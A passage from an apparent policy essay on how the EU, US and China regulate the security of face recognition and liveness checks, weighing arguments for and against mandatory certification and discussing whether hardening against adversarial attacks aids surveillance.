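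A standard with a similar name, EN 304 223 from the European telecommunications standards organisation ETSI, is already complete. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes it as a baseline for AI systems that use deep neural networks, with 13 principles covering design to retirement. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard builds on a British government code of practice. The Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, so a product that meets EN 304 223 is not presumed to comply with the Act. A photo library or an image search engine could use the standard voluntarily, but a specification for checking whether a product meets it was still in development when techUK wrote.

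### Who will do the assessing

In March 2026, the British standards and certification company BSI announced that the Dutch accreditation council had given it temporary accreditation to assess AI biometric systems under the Act (BSI, 2026). The accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by physical or behavioural traits. Accreditation shows that an organisation is competent to do the work, but a member state must also notify the organisation to the Commission before it can act as a notified body. BSI announced only the accreditation.

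BSI's customers would be companies that sell to private operators. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, Article 43 assigns the assessment to a public market surveillance authority, usually a data protection authority. These authorities know privacy law well but may have no experience attacking neural networks.

A notified body starts by examining the maker's quality management and technical documentation. Under the Act's Annex VII, it can demand further tests, run its own if the maker's tests don't satisfy it, and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. An assessor with that access could calculate gradients and attack the actual product, which none of the official tests described earlier has done. The Act permits this kind of test but does not require it in every assessment.

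Europe may lack the facilities for such tests. *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU* is a policy brief from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures how well a system performs, from certification, which confirms that the system meets set rules. It finds that the EU has no independent evaluator comparable to NIST and that public authorities rely mainly on NIST's results. Germany has a biometrics evaluation centre, and institutes in France and the Netherlands do some testing, but they generally don't publish their results.

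The agency proposes a shared collection of biometric data and a central testing platform. Collecting the data would be difficult, because EU law generally allows authorities to use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. Faces from border crossings would also represent travellers better than bank customers. eu-LISA has an interest in the proposal because it is an obvious candidate to run the platform, but NIST's free tests show that a public evaluator can provide comparisons that buyers can't get from suppliers. But the platform's first version would measure the accuracy of comparison algorithms and leave tests of complete products until later.

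### Rules that reach phones, banks and door terminals

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with digital elements, including phones, apps and door terminals. It requires makers to design products securely, deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Its list of "important" products includes biometric readers, which makers can assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards. The flaws Kaspersky found in the ZKTeco door terminal are the kind of problem this law was written for. The Act also requires protection against unauthorised access, and a regulator could argue that a phone that can be unlocked with a photograph fails this requirement. Manufacturers would probably reply, as they did to Which?, that face unlock is only a convenience.

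These standards are late too, though less so. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reports on drafts for 17 kinds of product, with final versions due by December 2026. The two laws also overlap, because a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's security requirements, as far as the maker's declaration covers them. The Digital Omnibus repeats this rule. Its effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept declarations that barely cover adversarial examples.

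EU identity rules apply more directly to some selfie checks. A company that issues qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones, must verify each customer's identity, and an outside body must audit the company at least every two years. ETSI TS 119 461, the technical standard for these identity checks, covers both presentation and injection attacks, and the Commission adopted it as a reference standard in 2025. Banks that open accounts instead follow anti-money-laundering law, and the European Banking Authority's guidelines under that law call for reliable face comparison and liveness detection in unattended remote checks. The same selfie software may therefore be subject to an outside audit when it helps to issue an electronic signature, but not when it helps to open a bank account.

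In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) set the false-match limits and independent testing requirement described earlier. They apply to federal agencies' online services. A private bank can adopt them or ask its supplier to meet them, but NIST can't fine a bank that does neither.

China regulates the use of face recognition more than its resistance to attack. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security took effect on 1 June 2025. An operator may not make face recognition the only way to prove identity where another method would achieve the same purpose, and must offer an alternative to anyone who doesn't want to use their face. Face data should stay on the device that captured it unless the law provides otherwise or the person separately consents to its transmission. Operators that store face data on 100,000 or more people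 must register with the authorities. Public places may have face recognition cameras only where public safety requires them, and must display signs.

The Chinese rules also require measures such as encryption, access control and intrusion detection, but they don't set a test for adversarial examples or fake videos. Their main security benefit is probably indirect. Keeping face data on devices leaves fewer central databases to steal from, and attackers can't exploit a face check when a customer uses a password or bank card instead.

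### The case for mandatory certification

The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how a market can lose its good products when buyers can't recognise them. Suppose a strong liveness check costs its supplier 30 cents per customer and is worth 40 cents to a bank, while a weak one costs 10 cents and is worth 12. If half the products are strong and the bank can't tell which, it will pay no more than the average value, 26 cents. The supplier of the strong check then loses at least 4 cents per customer and leaves the market, although the bank would have paid up to 40 cents for a check it knew was strong. A trustworthy certificate would let the bank tell the two apart.

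Suppliers' own tests don't solve this problem. The eu-LISA brief argues that suppliers may not reveal their methods or data, and that private laboratories usually test one supplier's system at a time and don't publish the details. This is a stronger argument for better information than for compulsory certificates. A government could require suppliers to take part in public tests and publish both error rates under their own names, and leave banks to choose. DHS's plan to name suppliers is a step towards this, although taking part is voluntary.

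A second argument concerns people who don't choose the product. A thief can open an account in the name of someone who has never dealt with the bank. Suppose a better check costs a bank an extra $200,000 a year and prevents 300 frauds, each of which would cost the bank $500 and the victim $800 in legal fees and lost time. The bank would save only $150,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the better check, even though the bank and the victims together would save $390,000. Better information wouldn't change the bank's decision, because the bank already knows that the check would cost it more than it would save.

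One alternative is to make the bank compensate the victims, which would leave it free to find the cheapest way to prevent fraud. But victims may not know which check failed or be able to prove it. The EU's new product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but exclude purely financial losses, so most victims of identity fraud could not use them against a supplier. Making banks pay automatically would avoid these difficulties and give banks their own reason to demand good tests.

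The third argument is that many services share a supplier. If hundreds of apps rent the same face network, one assessment of that network can replace hundreds. But each app still chooses its own threshold, limit on tries and liveness check. An assessor who looked only at the rented network would miss the gaps between components, which Allgrove says some suppliers consider outside their responsibility.

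### The case against, and the replies

Security tests go out of date. Under the Act, a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system can last up to four years, but iProov's percentages imply that injection attacks on iPhones grew almost twentyfold between the first and second halves of 2025. Article 43 requires a new assessment when a supplier substantially modifies the system, but a new attack can make an unchanged system unsafe. The rule may also slow repairs, because a supplier who wants to retrain a network after an attack has to work out whether this counts as a substantial modification. If it does, customers may have to wait for the assessment.

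Regulators can reduce this problem by issuing certificates that expire sooner and requiring regular retests. They can also let makers install urgent security updates before having them assessed. The Act already exempts changes from reassessment if the maker planned and documented them at the first assessment, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. It also requires makers to monitor their systems in use, so they can't ignore new attacks once they have a certificate.

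A harder objection to mandatory certification is that there is no agreed way to measure resistance to adversarial examples. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the success of the same attack depended heavily on what the attacker knew. A legal limit of 5% on attack success rates would mean little unless the law also specified the attack, the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries and the match threshold. If it specified all of these, suppliers could tune their products to that one test.

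The eu-LISA brief compares biometric tests with those for motorcycle helmets, which makers must test in conditions that resemble typical accidents. Few people would abolish helmet tests for failing to cover every accident. But an attacker can study a biometric test and exploit whatever it leaves out, so the comparison works best for crude and common attacks. A printed photograph is a well-defined fake that any laboratory can make, and a product that accepts it will fail against a great many attackers. A legal minimum for prints, screens and common forms of injection would therefore be useful now. For calculated images, a law could require makers to have someone who knows the product's defences attack it, and to report the assumptions and results, without setting a pass mark.

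Certification also costs small suppliers more per check. If an assessment costs $500,000 and a large supplier handles 100 million checks in a year, the assessment adds half a cent to each. For a supplier that handles 500,000, it adds $1. Small firms might leave the market, and more apps would then depend on the same few networks. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues more broadly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time.

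The Omnibus extends simpler documentation, proportionate assessment procedures and lower fines to firms with fewer than 750 employees, within certain financial limits, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Simpler paperwork does little to reduce the security testing, because a laboratory needs just as many attempts to test a small supplier's product. Public testing like NIST's would help small firms more, because taxpayers would pay most of the fixed cost.

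Small firms may also struggle to find out what they have to do. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) describes firms that know about the Act but don't know which standard covers their product or which funding programme might pay for compliance. A related objection is that the public can't easily see the choices made by the people who write the standards. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had taken up this issue with the Commission. It matters for face recognition because, if a standard set weak acceptance criteria, makers could assess themselves against them and still be presumed to meet the law.

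### Whether stronger face recognition means stronger surveillance

Some critics object to the goal of making systems resist attack. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kendra Albert and colleagues argued that attacks on machine learning can serve good purposes, such as helping people avoid oppressive surveillance, and that defences can therefore do harm. A protester who paints their face with stripes designed to fool a police camera is trying to change a system's output without permission. On a plain reading of Article 15, the system's maker has to defend against this as an attack.

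The AI Act strengthens this objection. Of the four products above, only the station watchlist is clearly required to withstand adversarial examples, and the bank check and the phone lock are not. The law therefore requires hardening that may help the authorities follow people, but not hardening that would mainly protect customers from thieves.

Banks and police mostly need protection against different attacks. A bank has to stop impersonation, while police running a watchlist also have to stop dodging. Reading passport chips, checking that images come from a real camera, asking for a second factor and limiting tries all make impersonation harder at a bank, but don't help a station camera recognise a painted face. A law on bank checks could therefore require these measures without improving surveillance. Other security improvements could still benefit both, because a supplier can sell the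 same hardened face network to banks and police, and adversarial training may help against both kinds of attack.

Poorly secured watchlist systems can also harm innocent people. Someone who tampers with the training data or a stored picture could make the system mistake an innocent person for a wanted one, and the police might then stop that person. Makers could in principle prevent these false matches without making recognition harder to evade, but Article 15 does not distinguish between protection against false matches and protection against evasion.

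Defenders of hardening add that leaving networks vulnerable is a poor way to protect freedom. Both protesters and terrorism suspects can use calculated patterns, but most people in a crowd won't. The patterns are also unreliable, as the face-paint trial showed, and a better network can later recognize faces in photographs that were altered to prevent it. A ban on live face recognition protects everyone in the street, whether or not they know about adversarial examples.

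That reply is convincing where courts and regulators enforce such bans. It is weaker where they don't, because a supplier can sell a hardened network to a government that does not limit its use, and people there may have few other ways to avoid recognition. The EU could respond by restricting exports of surveillance systems, a measure that certification cannot replace.
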